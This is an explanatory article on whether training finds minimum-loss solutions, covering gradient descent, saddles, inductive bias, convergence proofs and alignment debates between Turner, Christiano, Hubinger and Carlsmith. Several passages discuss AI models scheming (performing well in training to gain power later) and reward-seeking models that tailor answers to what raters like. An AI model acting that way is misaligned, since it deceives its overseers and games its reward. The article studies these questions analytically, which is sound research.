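# Whether learning systems find minimum-loss solutions

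## Loss, gradient descent and minima

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out the finished program. Engineers set up a system with many adjustable numbers and choose a score, called the loss, for how badly it does on a task. A computer then trains the system by changing the numbers to lower the loss. Because training lowers the loss, people often predict that it will produce solution A rather than solution B if A would get a lower loss.

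Forecasts about artificial intelligence often use training performance to predict what a system will be like. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on what will drive the decisions of powerful AI systems, starts from several rival forecasts, including that such systems will pursue reward for its own sake, that they will run on a patchwork of situation-specific habits, and that they will have some nearly arbitrary long-term goal. The essay points out that all of these forecasts are justified on the grounds that a system of the predicted kind would score highly in training. The "minimal-loss assumption" is a label for the family of claims behind such reasoning, which say that learning reaches the solution with the lowest loss, gets close to it, or tends towards it. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems do what people intend, disagree about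 how much of the assumption holds.

### What the loss measures

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic steps, and its parameters (or weights) are the numbers that determine what each step does. Large language models, which predict text, have billions of them. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) divides a deep learning system into four components: the network's architecture, the data, the task (which the loss expresses as a number) and the learning rule that updates the parameters. All four can be inspected, but they interact in very complicated ways.

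The usual loss for a language model is cross-entropy. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the piece that actually came next. The loss is close to zero when the model confidently predicts the right piece and large when it confidently predicts a wrong one.

Training loss is the average loss over the examples used in training. Expected loss is the average over the whole source those examples came from, including examples the system hasn't seen. *Notes on Deep Learning Theory* (Golikov, 2020) explains that people want to minimize expected loss but have only a finite sample, so they minimize training loss as a substitute. The two losses can have their minima in different places, so even a perfect minimizer of training loss may not minimize expected loss. *Optimization and Deep Learning*, a chapter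 of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, illustrates this with a smooth curve for expected loss and a bumpier one for training loss. On the horizontal axis, the minimum of expected loss is near 1.1 and the minimum of training loss is near 1.0.

The lowest possible loss can be above zero. Suppose the data are flips of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The best possible forecaster gives heads a probability of 70% on every flip and has an average loss of 0.88 bits per flip (a bit is the unit when the logarithm has base 2). A forecaster who always gives 50% has a loss of 1 bit. The 0.88 bits are irreducible loss, so learning can remove only the other 0.12. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) states that, in general, expected cross-entropy loss exactly equals the entropy of the data (the randomness that remains once the input is known) plus the average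 gap between the true probabilities and the model's. Training loss can drop below the irreducible loss because a network with enough parameters can memorize the result of each flip in its sample, but this doesn't help it predict the next flip.

Nobody knows the entropy of human text, so researchers estimate it by extrapolation. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) fitted the formula A/N^α + B/D^β + E to the losses from about 700 training runs, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of data. As N and D grow without limit, the first two terms vanish, leaving E. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) extrapolated from publicly released models to a floor of about 0.593 bits per byte of text. The best model in that comparison, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2-Base, achieved 0.638, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base achieved 0.682. By that estimate, Kimi-K2-Base's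 loss could fall by at most about 7%. These floors are extrapolated beyond the data, though, and depend on the setup. In the synthetic-data experiments, E changed with the mixture of web text and machine-rephrased text.

### Going downhill

The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per parameter, giving how fast the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its entry, then computes the gradient again and repeats:

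new θ = old θ − η × gradient

Here θ stands for all the parameters together and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Vastola, Gershman and Rajan (2025), in *Gradient Descent as Loss Landscape Navigation*, show that this rule is the best answer to a very short-sighted question. Pretend that the loss is a straight slope around the current position, and look for the change Δθ that makes

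‖Δθ‖²/2η + gradient · Δθ

as small as possible. The first term penalizes long steps, since the straight-slope approximation fails far from home. The second is the predicted change in loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives Δθ = −η × gradient, which is gradient descent. Nothing in the formula depends on what the loss is like anywhere else.

Calculating the exact gradient over a huge dataset at every step takes too much computation. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few examples at a time, so each step goes only roughly downhill.

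Gradient descent stops moving when it reaches a stationary point, where the gradient is zero. A stationary point may be a local minimum, where no small change to the system's parameters can lower the loss. A local minimum may or may not be the global minimum, which has the lowest loss that any setting of the same system can reach.

A system with a single parameter w is enough to see the difference. Let its loss be

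L(w) = (w² − 1)² + 0.3w + 0.31

The slope of the loss is 4w³ − 4w + 0.3, which is zero at three points. The loss has a global minimum of about 0.005 at w ≈ −1.04, a local minimum of about 0.60 at w ≈ 0.96, and a local maximum of about 1.32 between them, at w ≈ 0.075. If gradient descent starts at w = 0.5 with a learning rate of 0.05, the slope there is −1.2, so the first step increases w by 0.06.

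| Steps taken | w | Slope | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.20 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.56 | −1.24 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 0.79 | −0.88 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.93 | −0.19 | 0.61 |
| 20 | 0.96 | about 0 | 0.60 |

After twenty steps the system is at the bottom of the shallow valley, and it will stay there. The solution at −1.04 has less than a hundredth of the loss, but to reach it w would have to go back over the crest, and every small step toward the crest raises the loss. So the inference "A has lower loss than B, therefore training produces A" fails in this case, even though each step lowered the loss as it should.

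The starting point and the details of the procedure determine which valley gradient descent reaches. With small steps, it ends in the shallow valley if it starts to the right of the crest and in the deep one if it starts to the left. Larger steps can change that. From w = 1.5, a learning rate of 0.05 leads to the shallow valley, but a rate of 0.2 moves w past the crest to −0.06 in the first step, and the following steps settle in the deep valley. Noise can have a similar effect. According to Dive into Deep Learning, one benefit of SGD is that variation between batches can knock parameters out of a local minimum.

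Vastola and colleagues ran the same kind of comparison on a loss with two valleys. Gradient descent ended in the shallower valley, a local minimum. They then computed the path that does best over its whole length. It climbed out of the shallower valley, raising the loss along the way, and ended at the global minimum. But their calculation used the shape of the entire landscape, which nobody knows for a large network.

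### Why one dimension misleads

It is natural to carry this picture over to real networks and imagine a landscape full of traps. One more parameter is enough to upset it. Call it v, and let the loss be

L(w, v) = (w² + v² − 1)² + 0.3w + 0.31

Along the line v = 0, the loss is exactly the old curve with its two valleys. The full landscape is a circular trough around a central hump, and the trough's floor slopes gently from one side to the other. The old shallow minimum at w ≈ 0.96 is still a stationary point, but the loss now decreases as v moves away from zero in either direction. It has become a saddle point, where the loss curves up in some directions and down in others. Gradient descent started at w = 0.5 and v = 0.01 moves toward the saddle, slows down near it because the loss there is nearly flat, and then follows the trough around to the deep valley, which is the only minimum left.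 This takes several hundred steps instead of twenty.

In the classic paper *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization*, Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) argued that saddles of this sort matter more as the number of parameters grows. At a minimum, the loss has to curve upward in every direction. If an independent coin flip decided the curvature in each direction, ten directions would all curve upward about once in a thousand times, and a million effectively never. Real curvatures are not independent coin flips, and upward curvature becomes more likely as the loss gets lower. In the random landscapes that physicists had already analyzed, stationary points with high loss are therefore almost all saddles, and the minima have a loss close to the global minimum's. Dauphin and colleagues found qualitatively the same pattern in a small network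 trained on shrunken images of digits and objects, where stationary points with higher error had a larger share of downward-curving directions.

Real networks have a counterpart to the trough too. According to Huang and Deng's 2026 review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, curved paths of near-zero loss connect the separate solutions that SGD finds, even where the straight line between two of them crosses a ridge. In the example above, the straight line from the saddle to the deep valley goes over the hump, but the path around it never rises.

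Extra parameters do not guarantee a way out of a bad valley. The two-valley loss that Vastola and colleagues used, (θ₁² − 1)² + θ₂² − θ₁/2, already has two parameters. Both valleys remain because changing θ₂ from zero only raises the loss, so it opens no path around the barrier between them. Huang and Deng also warn that the argument from random landscapes needs assumptions that nobody has verified for practical architectures. Low-dimensional drawings cannot settle whether large networks have bad valleys.

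### When solutions tie

The one-parameter curve also hides that many solutions can share the lowest loss. For example, suppose a model receives two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Its only training example is the input (1, 1) with the correct answer 2, and its loss is (w₁ + w₂ − 2)². Every pair of weights that adds up to 2 has a loss of zero, so the global minima form an infinite line.

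Gradient descent still reaches one particular solution, which depends on the starting weights. Both weights have the same gradient, so they always move by the same amount. From (0, 0) they reach (1, 1), and from (1, 0) they reach (1.5, 0.5). On the new input (1, 0), the first solution predicts 1 and the second predicts 1.5, and the training loss does not determine which is right.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learning system favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. In this toy case it comes from the update rule and the starting point. It matters a great deal in large networks because, as Golikov describes, networks of practical size can fit their training data perfectly while also fitting a further set of examples with random labels. A network like that has zero training error but is useless on new data. Such networks exist for ordinary tasks, yet gradient descent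 typically finds ones that perform well. Since both kinds have zero training error, something other than minimizing the training loss selects the good ones. Their lower expected loss does not support the minimal-loss assumption, because the training process never computed the expected loss.

### Shaped by a loss, or pursuing it

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by acting instead of by matching known answers. The system, called an agent, has a policy, which is its rule for choosing actions in each situation. It receives a numerical reward, which training is meant to increase. The same mathematics applies if the negative of the expected reward is treated as the loss. The lowest-loss solution is then the policy with the highest expected reward.

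"The model minimizes its loss" can mean that training changed the parameters in ways that lowered the loss, or that the model has some internal representation of the loss and picks its outputs to lower it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimized to do from what, if anything, it optimizes for. It reserves the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching. Similarly, training an ordinary image classifier searches for parameters that produce few errors, and the classifier just applies them. After training, its outputs depend on its parameters and its input,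 and no one needs to compute a loss.

A network could also be an optimizer with its own objective, in which case a low loss is weak evidence of what that objective is. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to get through mazes in which every door happens to be red. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. An agent that seeks doors and an agent that seeks red things earn identical rewards in those mazes, but they would behave differently in a maze with blue doors and some red objects. Like the different weights in the previous example, the two goals do equally well in training, so assuming that training reaches the minimum doesn't determine which one the agent learns.

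The claim that a system "wants a low loss" is ambiguous. One system might care about the number that the training computer stores as the loss, while another might care about predictions that match the world, weighing its errors as the loss formula does. If both could access the computer's memory, only the first would have a reason to overwrite the number. Without that access, the two can make the same predictions and get the same loss.

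*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* reasons carefully from scores because it separates which motivations would earn the highest reward from which ones training produces. It calls a computation inside the model "selected" when the behavior it causes gives that computation more influence, whatever its aim. Several quite different motivations can tie for the highest reward, including seeking reward itself and seeking some distant goal for which high reward is a useful step. To choose between them, the essay uses inductive biases, which it calls implicit priors, such as a preference for simpler motivations or habits left over from earlier training on text. It also doesn't assume that training reaches the highest reward. It suggests that many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without learning certain tricks that would have raised their reward, because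 they never tried them.

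## Five readings of the minimal-loss assumption

"Training favors low loss" can be read in several ways, some much stronger than others. This table separates five of them, because it is easy to defend a weak reading and then draw a conclusion that requires a strong one. A and B are two solutions available to the same network, and loss means training loss.

| Reading | Claim | What would refute it |
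|---|---|---|
| Strict | Training ends at a global minimum. | Any setting of the same network with a lower loss |
| Near-minimum | Training ends within a stated margin of the lowest loss. | A setting that beats the trained one by more than the margin |
| Local | Training ends where no small change lowers the loss. | One small change that lowers it |
| Comparative | If A has a lower loss than B, training is more likely to produce A. | Repeated runs that produce B more often than A |
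| Joint | Loss and inductive bias together determine what training produces. | A change in the loss gap between A and B that leaves their odds the same while the bias stays fixed |

The strict reading is the easiest to refute because doing so doesn't require finding the global minimum. If further training lowers the loss, the network was not at a global minimum beforehand.

The near-minimum reading has no content until someone states the margin. For expected loss, the earlier estimate of irreducible loss gives a margin of about 7% for Kimi-K2-Base. Solutions within that margin can still differ in many ways.

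The local reading is false if the gradient isn't zero, but a zero gradient doesn't confirm it, since the network could be at a saddle point.

The comparative reading is about probabilities, so testing it takes many runs. On the one-parameter curve with two valleys, a run with small steps reaches the deep valley only if it starts to the left of w = 0.075. If the starting point is drawn uniformly from −1.5 to 1.5, a run has a 52.5% chance of reaching the deep valley, and the comparative reading is barely true. If the range is −1 to 2, the chance is only 36%, and the reading is false. The result changes because a different share of the starting points leads to each valley, even though the valleys' losses stay the same.

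The joint reading is the hardest to refute, because people can explain any surprising result by an inductive bias nobody had mentioned before. Testing it requires measuring the bias separately and then using that measurement to predict the outcome of a new run.

### Which readings imply which

The strict reading implies the near-minimum reading, whatever the margin, and it implies the local reading, because no change of any size improves on a global minimum. Neither of these implies the strict reading, and neither implies the other. A run that ends in the shallow valley satisfies the local reading, but its loss is more than a hundred times the minimum. A run that stops just short of the bottom of the deep valley satisfies the near-minimum reading but not the local one, because a small change would still lower the loss.

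The strict reading doesn't imply the comparative one, because it applies to the global minima as a group rather than to each one. In the earlier model with two weights and the loss (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², gradient descent from (0, 0) always heads for (1, 1), which is a global minimum. It never produces (3, −1), which also has a loss of zero, so (3, −1) is no more likely than the worse solutions that training also never produces. If the engineers stop the run early, at (0.9, 0.9), they get a solution with a loss of 0.04, though they could never have gotten (3, −1).

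The comparative reading also does not imply the strict one. Suppose training has a 1% chance of finding the best solution and a 0.5% chance of finding each of 198 slightly worse ones. The best solution is more likely than any other, yet training produces something else 99% of the time. Showing that a solution is more likely than each alternative is therefore not enough to predict it without knowing how many alternatives there are.

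A simple formula shows how the joint reading relates to the others:

odds of A over B = bias ratio × e^(β × (loss of B − loss of A))

The bias ratio is what the odds of A over B would be if their losses were equal, and β is how strongly training favors lower loss. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that SGD follows it. Suppose that the bias favors B by 1,000 to 1 and that A's loss is lower by 0.01. With β = 100, the loss term multiplies A's odds by about 2.7, and B is still more likely by about 370 to 1. With β = 1,000, it multiplies them by about 22,000, and A becomes more likely by about 22 to 1. As β grows without limit, the bias matters only when the losses are equal. For ordinary values of β, the formula supports a weakened comparative reading, in which a lower loss makes A more likely than it would otherwise be.

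*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* uses a joint reading. It compares its method to Bayesian inference, in which a prior probability is multiplied by the support from the evidence. It recommends treating an AI's likely motivations as draws from the resulting distribution, instead of picking whichever motivation the reward favors most. *Physics of RL* (2026) explores a similar trade-off in a mathematical toy model that relates the probability of reward-seeking reasoning before reinforcement learning to the diversity of the training tasks. A rarer starting tendency can still dominate after training if the tasks are diverse enough. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so for each tenfold drop in the starting probability, diversity must increase by about the same factor for the tendency to dominate.

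The joint reading is less useful if the order of events during training matters a lot. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which the solution a model learns can depend on the strategies it explores first. The behavioral selection essay gives the example of an AI that tries a trick early in training, gets caught a few times, and never tries it again, even though a subtler version would have earned more reward. The essay says its method won't be very helpful if training mostly works like this. People could count the history of a run as part of its inductive bias, but then they wouldn't know the bias until the run was over.

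### Christiano and Turner on lower loss as a reason

*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes the belief that reinforcement learning produces agents that care about reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, calls an agent a reward optimizer if it reliably chooses getting reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot earns reward by putting trash away, training strengthens the computations it used to spot and grab the trash. Training is no more likely to strengthen a thought because it is about reward than because it is about the color of the walls.

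Turner disputes the obvious reply that training selects agents for high reward and so should produce agents that pursue reward. Turner thinks the same reasoning would wrongly imply that natural selection, which favored genetic fitness, produced creatures that pursue it. Turner also points out that selecting for reward equally selects for whatever always comes with reward, such as reaching red objects when the goal is the only red thing around.

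*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows this sort of selection in a small artificial policy trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at a task and makes the better ones more likely. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. Actions could also have a trait that correlated with this quality but didn't affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, but it couldn't spread if no action had it.

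The paper tracks such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait to its covariance with success. Suppose half of a model's answers are polite, and one round of training multiplies the frequency of polite answers by 1.2 and that of the others by 0.8. Now 60% of the answers are polite, though politeness was not a criterion for reward. This supports Turner's premise, with the qualification that selection for a trait correlated with reward is as strong as selection for reward itself only if the correlation is perfect.

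In the comments under Turner's essay, Paul Christiano, then head of the Alignment Research Center, agreed that gradient descent generally won't find the optimal policy but thought Turner had drawn far too strong a conclusion. If model A gets a lower loss than model B, Christiano wrote, that is a "strong prima facie" reason to expect gradient descent to learn A, and complications in the loss landscape don't remove that reason. Christiano asked which particular failure of gradient descent Turner had in mind and why it would occur here. Christiano also asked how GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, could have got from statistical associations between words to their meanings if training can only reinforce what a network is already thinking about.

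Turner replied that Christiano's reason, though possibly a good one, isn't a mechanism. A mechanism would explain causally how training produces A, whereas comparing losses gives a reason to expect A. On GPT-3, Turner answered that supervised learning, where the data contain the right answers, provides exact gradients towards the desired output, while reinforcement learning doesn't. A reinforcement learning agent also influences which experiences it learns from, so it may avoid behavior that would have earned more reward.

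Much of this dispute comes from conflating two claims. The first is that training produces the model with the lowest loss, and the second is that this model pursues reward. Turner's point that "selected for X" doesn't imply "optimizes X" is an objection to the second claim. It would hold even if the strict reading were true, because models with different aims can have the same minimum loss, like the door-seeker and the red-seeker in the maze. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026) warns that such models can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

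Christiano replies that the tie is rarely exact. Unless developers go to extraordinary lengths, the reward will differ a little from any reasonable description of the task. If human ratings determine the reward, a model that works out which answer the rater will like best can almost always do slightly better than one that just does the task. To conclude that training will produce a reward optimizer, Christiano needs the weakened comparative reading, in which lower loss counts in A's favor, and needs training to be sensitive to a small advantage. Another commenter doubted that training is this sensitive, because regularization, which penalizes things like large weights, could favor one policy even if a rival has been earning slightly more reward.

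Turner's objection about mechanisms doesn't defeat Christiano's modest claim. Even without a causal story, a comparison of losses can be good evidence if such comparisons have reliably predicted what networks learn. The objection matters more when there is no such record, as with kinds of AI system that nobody has trained yet. Turner has since partly conceded the point about reward, because language models begin reinforcement learning already knowing what reward is, so training can strengthen their existing thoughts about it. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't by itself turn a model into a reward optimizer.

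In another reply to Turner, Christiano described predicting a language model's behavior by estimating what it knows and how well it can reason, then asking how something with that knowledge and ability would best predict the next piece of text. He said that this generally works well for GPT-3, though far from perfectly, and invited Turner to show that thinking about individual SGD steps leads to better predictions. The method doesn't depend on the strict reading, or even the near-minimum one, because a model may lack a great deal of knowledge that would lower its loss, so long as it makes good use of the knowledge it has.

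### Turner and Hubinger on comparing losses in words

The argument resumed in 2023 around Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might perform well in training in order to gain power later. Turner objected to a common pattern of reasoning. Someone describes an algorithm in English, such as a bundle of rules of thumb for predicting text. They then think of another algorithm that sounds as if it would get a lower loss, such as working out the whole situation afresh for every word, and conclude that SGD has an incentive to pick the second.

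Turner thought loss doesn't constrain training that tightly. As evidence, Turner cited early stopping, where engineers end training before the loss stops falling, and distillation, where a network learns from a larger network's outputs and reaches a lower loss than ordinary training would give it. Turner's third point was the weakness of existing theory. As Turner understood it, the best results of one kind could guarantee an error rate of at most 2.7% on a standard set of handwritten digits, for a system whose measured error rate was 2%. Turner called this a big achievement but thought it far too little to support confident reasoning about loss minimization. The theoretical point is the least direct of the three, because a bound on errors is little help in predicting which of two algorithms SGD would find.

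Evan Hubinger, lead author of *Risks from Learned Optimization*, thought that Turner had misread the claim. He said that training does push models to perform well, but that a model can perform well without thinking about training at all. On comparing losses, he argued that SGD selects models on some combination of loss and inductive bias, in unknown proportions. Optimizing for both at once is hard to reason about, so he proposed two simpler problems: finding the lowest loss at a given level of bias, and finding the solution that the bias favors most at a given level of loss.

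Some made-up numbers show how this works. Let the "bias cost" of a solution be higher the less the system's inductive bias favors it.

| Solution | Loss | Bias cost |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 10 |
| Q | 0.12 | 4 |
| R | 0.20 | 3 |
| S | 0.30 | 1 |

Q has the lowest loss among solutions with a bias cost of at most 5, and the lowest bias cost among solutions with a loss of at most 0.15. So the two problems can have the same answer, as Hubinger suggests, but only with suitable limits. With a bias cost limit of 10, the first problem gives P instead, and with a limit of 3 it gives R.

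Hubinger's two problems can have the same solution even if minimizing a weighted sum of loss and bias cost would never produce it. R solves both problems if the limits are a bias cost of 3 and a loss of 0.25. But suppose that SGD minimizes the loss plus λ times the bias cost, for some fixed λ. R would then need λ to be above 0.08 to beat Q and below 0.05 to beat S, so no value of λ would produce R.

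Hubinger preferred to fix the loss at the level of performance people expect from powerful future models, then ask which kind of model reaches that level most easily. This approach requires the joint reading and an estimate of future performance, but not the assumption that training reaches a minimum.

Turner first responded that this sounded more reasonable, but that hardly anyone who reasons about loss is this careful. Turner suspected that people defend the careful claim but use the careless one. Hubinger declined to answer for other people's arguments. On reflection, Turner decided that the two problems didn't help, and denied that anyone *knows* that SGD selects on such a combination in the sense Hubinger's argument needs. Someone in the thread expressed the difficulty well by asking what "training selects for low loss algorithms" predicts when stated without the phrase "selects for".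 The claim that many small downhill steps add up to a stable trade-off between loss and bias needs separate evidence.

Carlsmith had heard the argument about two problems from Hubinger and wasn't fully persuaded either, for a different reason. He distinguishes two ways a property like simplicity could affect what SGD selects. It could contribute to reward, as when a simpler goal takes up fewer parameters and leaves more for other work. Or it could be an extra criterion, which SGD favors even when that means somewhat less reward. If properties matter only through reward, knowing which model gets the most reward is nearly enough to predict which one SGD selects. If there are extra criteria, SGD can select a model that does worse in training, just as scientists sometimes prefer a simple theory to one that fits the data better.

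Even granting the extra criteria, Carlsmith would look at reward first. This is like guessing which house a buyer chose when the buyer tried very hard to find the cheapest one but also had other preferences that nobody understands well. Carlsmith would guess by price, which is sensible if the prices are far apart. If fifty houses cost within a few dollars of each other, price is little help in guessing, because the choice depends on the other preferences.

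### Slack

Carlsmith calls this sort of looseness "slack." *On "slack" in training* (Carlsmith, 2023), a section of the same report, describes it as how much room training leaves for behavior that earns less than the maximum reward. It compares a low-slack process to a finance firm that fires anyone who falls behind on profits, and a high-slack process to a firm whose employees drink martinis at lunch and only have to make some money some of the time. Carlsmith admits to having no good way to make the idea much more precise and says it may turn out to be misleading.

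In the formula for the joint reading, high slack corresponds to a low β. Slack differs from distance to the global minimum, however, because Carlsmith compares the reward a model earns with the reward it could earn *given its capabilities*. A weak model under low slack might use all its capabilities and still be far from the best setting of its parameters.

Carlsmith's main example is a model that gets a reward for collecting gold coins. Suppose each training environment contains 100 gold coins and nothing else made of gold. A model that pursues gold coins collects all 100, and so does a model that pursues any gold object. A third model, which sometimes pursues red objects instead, collects 97. Training eliminates the third model if slack is low, but all three remain possible if slack is high.

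Low slack does not separate the first two models, because they earn exactly the same reward. Separating them requires different training data. If the developers add environments where gold cupcakes are easier to get than gold coins, and still reward only the coins, the model that pursues any kind of gold starts to lose reward. More pressure and more varied data therefore address different problems. Turner's point about red objects holds under any amount of pressure, but developers can weaken it by adding red objects that earn no reward.

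Slack matters most when an argument depends on a small difference. In one rough calculation about scheming, Carlsmith weighs an extra 0.1% of a model's computation against a saving of 0.0001% of its parameters. Carlsmith grants that both could easily be outweighed by other factors, such as how early the developers stop training or how much space they give the model to write out its reasoning. So these arguments need a strong form of the comparative reading, in which even tiny differences in reward change what training produces. Carlsmith doesn't assert that form, but makes the arguments conditional on slack being low.

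Carlsmith guesses that slack is lower in pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text, than in the reinforcement learning that follows. Developers might be able to reduce it by training for longer and on more data. Carlsmith leans towards wanting less slack, because that would give people more confidence about what kind of model they will end up with. Some people instead hope that slack will let a model learn to be honest even though human raters will sometimes reward misleading answers. This looks like wishful thinking to Carlsmith, because slack would allow a model to depart from the behavior that earns the most reward but gives no reason to think that it would depart in the direction of honesty.

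Carlsmith does mention one possible reason, that "just be honest" may be a simpler or more natural policy than the alternatives. This is a claim about inductive bias, and the preference for low slack depends on such claims because less slack gives the reward, including its mistakes, more control over the result and the bias less. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* suggests that more slack could help. It predicts that flawed rewards will count against the motivations developers intend, but also that training will stop well short of optimal behavior. Intended motivations could then keep a lot of influence, especially if the developers' written guidelines and the model's earlier training on human text make those motivations salient from the start.

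## Can networks reach the lowest training loss?

The strict reading is hard to confirm for most networks because nobody knows their lowest possible loss. Overparameterized networks, which have more parameters than training examples, are often an exception. If such a network can fit every example exactly, its lowest possible training loss is zero, and researchers can check whether training reaches it. This is the most favorable case for the strict reading, but it excludes language models because their training loss stays well above zero.

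### Fitting random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ran the best-known test. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten categories, and replaced every label with a random one. No rule connects such labels to the images, so a network can only memorize them. A network with about 1.65 million parameters still got every training label right. On new images it was right about 10% of the time, no better than guessing. Trained on the true labels, the same network also made no training errors and got about 86% of new images right. On ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned about 95% of the random labels.

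Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels for n different examples of d numbers each. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 numbers each, so 103,072 weights would be enough, about a sixteenth of what their network had.

The proof uses rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. It first uses d weights to turn each example into a different number, then sorts the examples by that number. Each example gets its own unit, which switches on just before that example. Going through the examples in order, one can set each unit's output weight so that the network's total output is correct for its example. Later units are off for that example, so setting their weights doesn't change the result. The evidence that SGD can find such a solution comes from the experiment, since the proof shows only that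 one exists.

A network with zero training error still has a positive cross-entropy loss, because that loss is zero only if the network gives the right answer a probability of exactly 1. Suppose there are two possible answers and the network's score for the right one is higher by z. The loss is then ln(1 + e^(−z)), which is about 0.0067 for z = 5 and 0.000045 for z = 10, but never zero. Training can always lower the loss further by increasing z, so no setting of the parameters is a global minimum.

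The same thing can happen with squared error. Suppose the correct output jumps from 0 to 1 at some point, and the inputs are spread evenly over an interval of length 1. Two ReLUs can make a ramp of width ε that starts at the jump, with an expected loss of ε/3. A steeper ramp always has a lower loss, so there is no best one. Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *On the existence of global minima and convergence analyses*, point out that without a global minimum, the parameters must grow without limit as the loss approaches its lower bound. They prove that a global minimum exists for networks with one input and one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) if the correct output never changes faster than some fixed rate. They found almost no such results for other networks. Where no global minimum exists, the strict reading makes sense only if it means that the loss gets arbitrarily close to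 its lower bound.

### Why very wide networks get there

Mathematicians can prove that gradient descent brings the training loss to zero in very wide networks, which have many units in each layer. They do this by tracking the network's outputs instead of its parameters. Golikov derives this proof for gradient descent with very small steps.

Let e₁ to eₙ be the network's errors on the n training examples, meaning its output minus the correct answer, and let the loss be the squared error. When gradient descent corrects the output on example j, it changes parameters that also affect example i. Write K_ij for the size of this side effect. To calculate it, take the gradient of the output on each of the two examples, multiply the gradients entry by entry, and add up the results. Apart from a constant factor, the errors then follow

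rate of change of e_i = −(K_i1 e₁ + K_i2 e₂ + … + K_in eₙ)

The table of numbers K is the neural tangent kernel. If it stays constant during training, the equation is easy to solve. For two examples with K₁₁ = K₂₂ = 1 and K₁₂ = K₂₁ = 0.5, the sum of the errors shrinks at a rate of 1.5 and their difference at a rate of 0.5, so both errors shrink exponentially to zero. In general, all the errors shrink to zero if the slowest rate, λ_min, is above zero. If the two examples had the same input, all four entries would be 1 and the difference between the errors would never shrink, because the network must give both examples the same output. K doesn't depend on the correct answers, so the argument also covers random labels.

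This argument requires K to stay nearly constant, but K changes when the parameters do. Making the network wider reduces this change. Suppose the output is the sum of m units' contributions divided by √m. If every unit's contribution moves by δ in the helpful direction, the output changes by √m × δ. To change the output by 1, each contribution has to move by only 1/√m, which is 0.01 for 10,000 units. Each parameter therefore has to move less in a wider network, and in the limit of infinite width K doesn't change at all.

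*Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) proves that gradient descent with a constant step size converges to a global minimum, with the loss falling exponentially, if the network's width is at least of the order of 1/λ_min².

The required widths can be enormous, though. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) cites analyses that need a width of the order of n⁶/λ⁴, where n is the number of training examples and λ is a similar slowest rate. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, n⁶ alone is about 10²⁸. A less demanding theorem it cites requires the square root of the number of parameters to exceed the number of examples, which for CIFAR-10 means more than 2.5 billion parameters. The network that memorized the random labels had less than a thousandth of that, so these theorems don't explain its success.

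They also describe an unusual kind of learning. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) notes that networks in this regime behave essentially like linear models and don't learn meaningful features, such as detectors for edges or faces. Golikov notes that the kernel changes during training in networks of realistic size. The 2026 paper develops convergence tools that apply to a broad class of architectures and to larger learning rates, but the best evidence that ordinary overparameterized networks reach zero error still comes from experiments.

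### Small networks and bad valleys

In *Training a 3-node neural network is NP-complete* (1992), Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network of three units, two of which feed the third. Each unit outputs one of two values, depending on whether a weighted sum passes a threshold. They proved that deciding whether any choice of weights fits all the training examples is NP-complete. Unless P = NP, which is still an open question, no method, including gradient descent, can solve every case in a number of steps that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. But the theorem is about worst-case datasets and a network too small to fit every dataset. If the network has one hidden unit per training example, some choice of weights always fits them all.

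Bad local minima can occur even when the data aren't designed to produce them. Safran and Shamir (2018), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, used one small network to label random inputs and asked whether a second network of the same shape could learn to match it. Copying the first network's weights would give zero loss. They gave a computer-assisted proof that networks of 6 to 20 units also have local minima with a loss above zero. In their experiments, gradient descent often got stuck in one, and more often in larger networks. Giving the second network slightly more units than the first made these minima much rarer.

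Adding units to a ReLU network can't remove every bad local minimum. If every unit in one layer is off for every input, the network's output is constant. If that constant is the average of the correct answers, no small change to the network's parameters can lower the squared error. Golikov reports proofs that every local minimum is global in linear networks and in sufficiently wide non-linear ones, but the second result can't hold for plain ReLU networks, because they can have these bad minima at any width.

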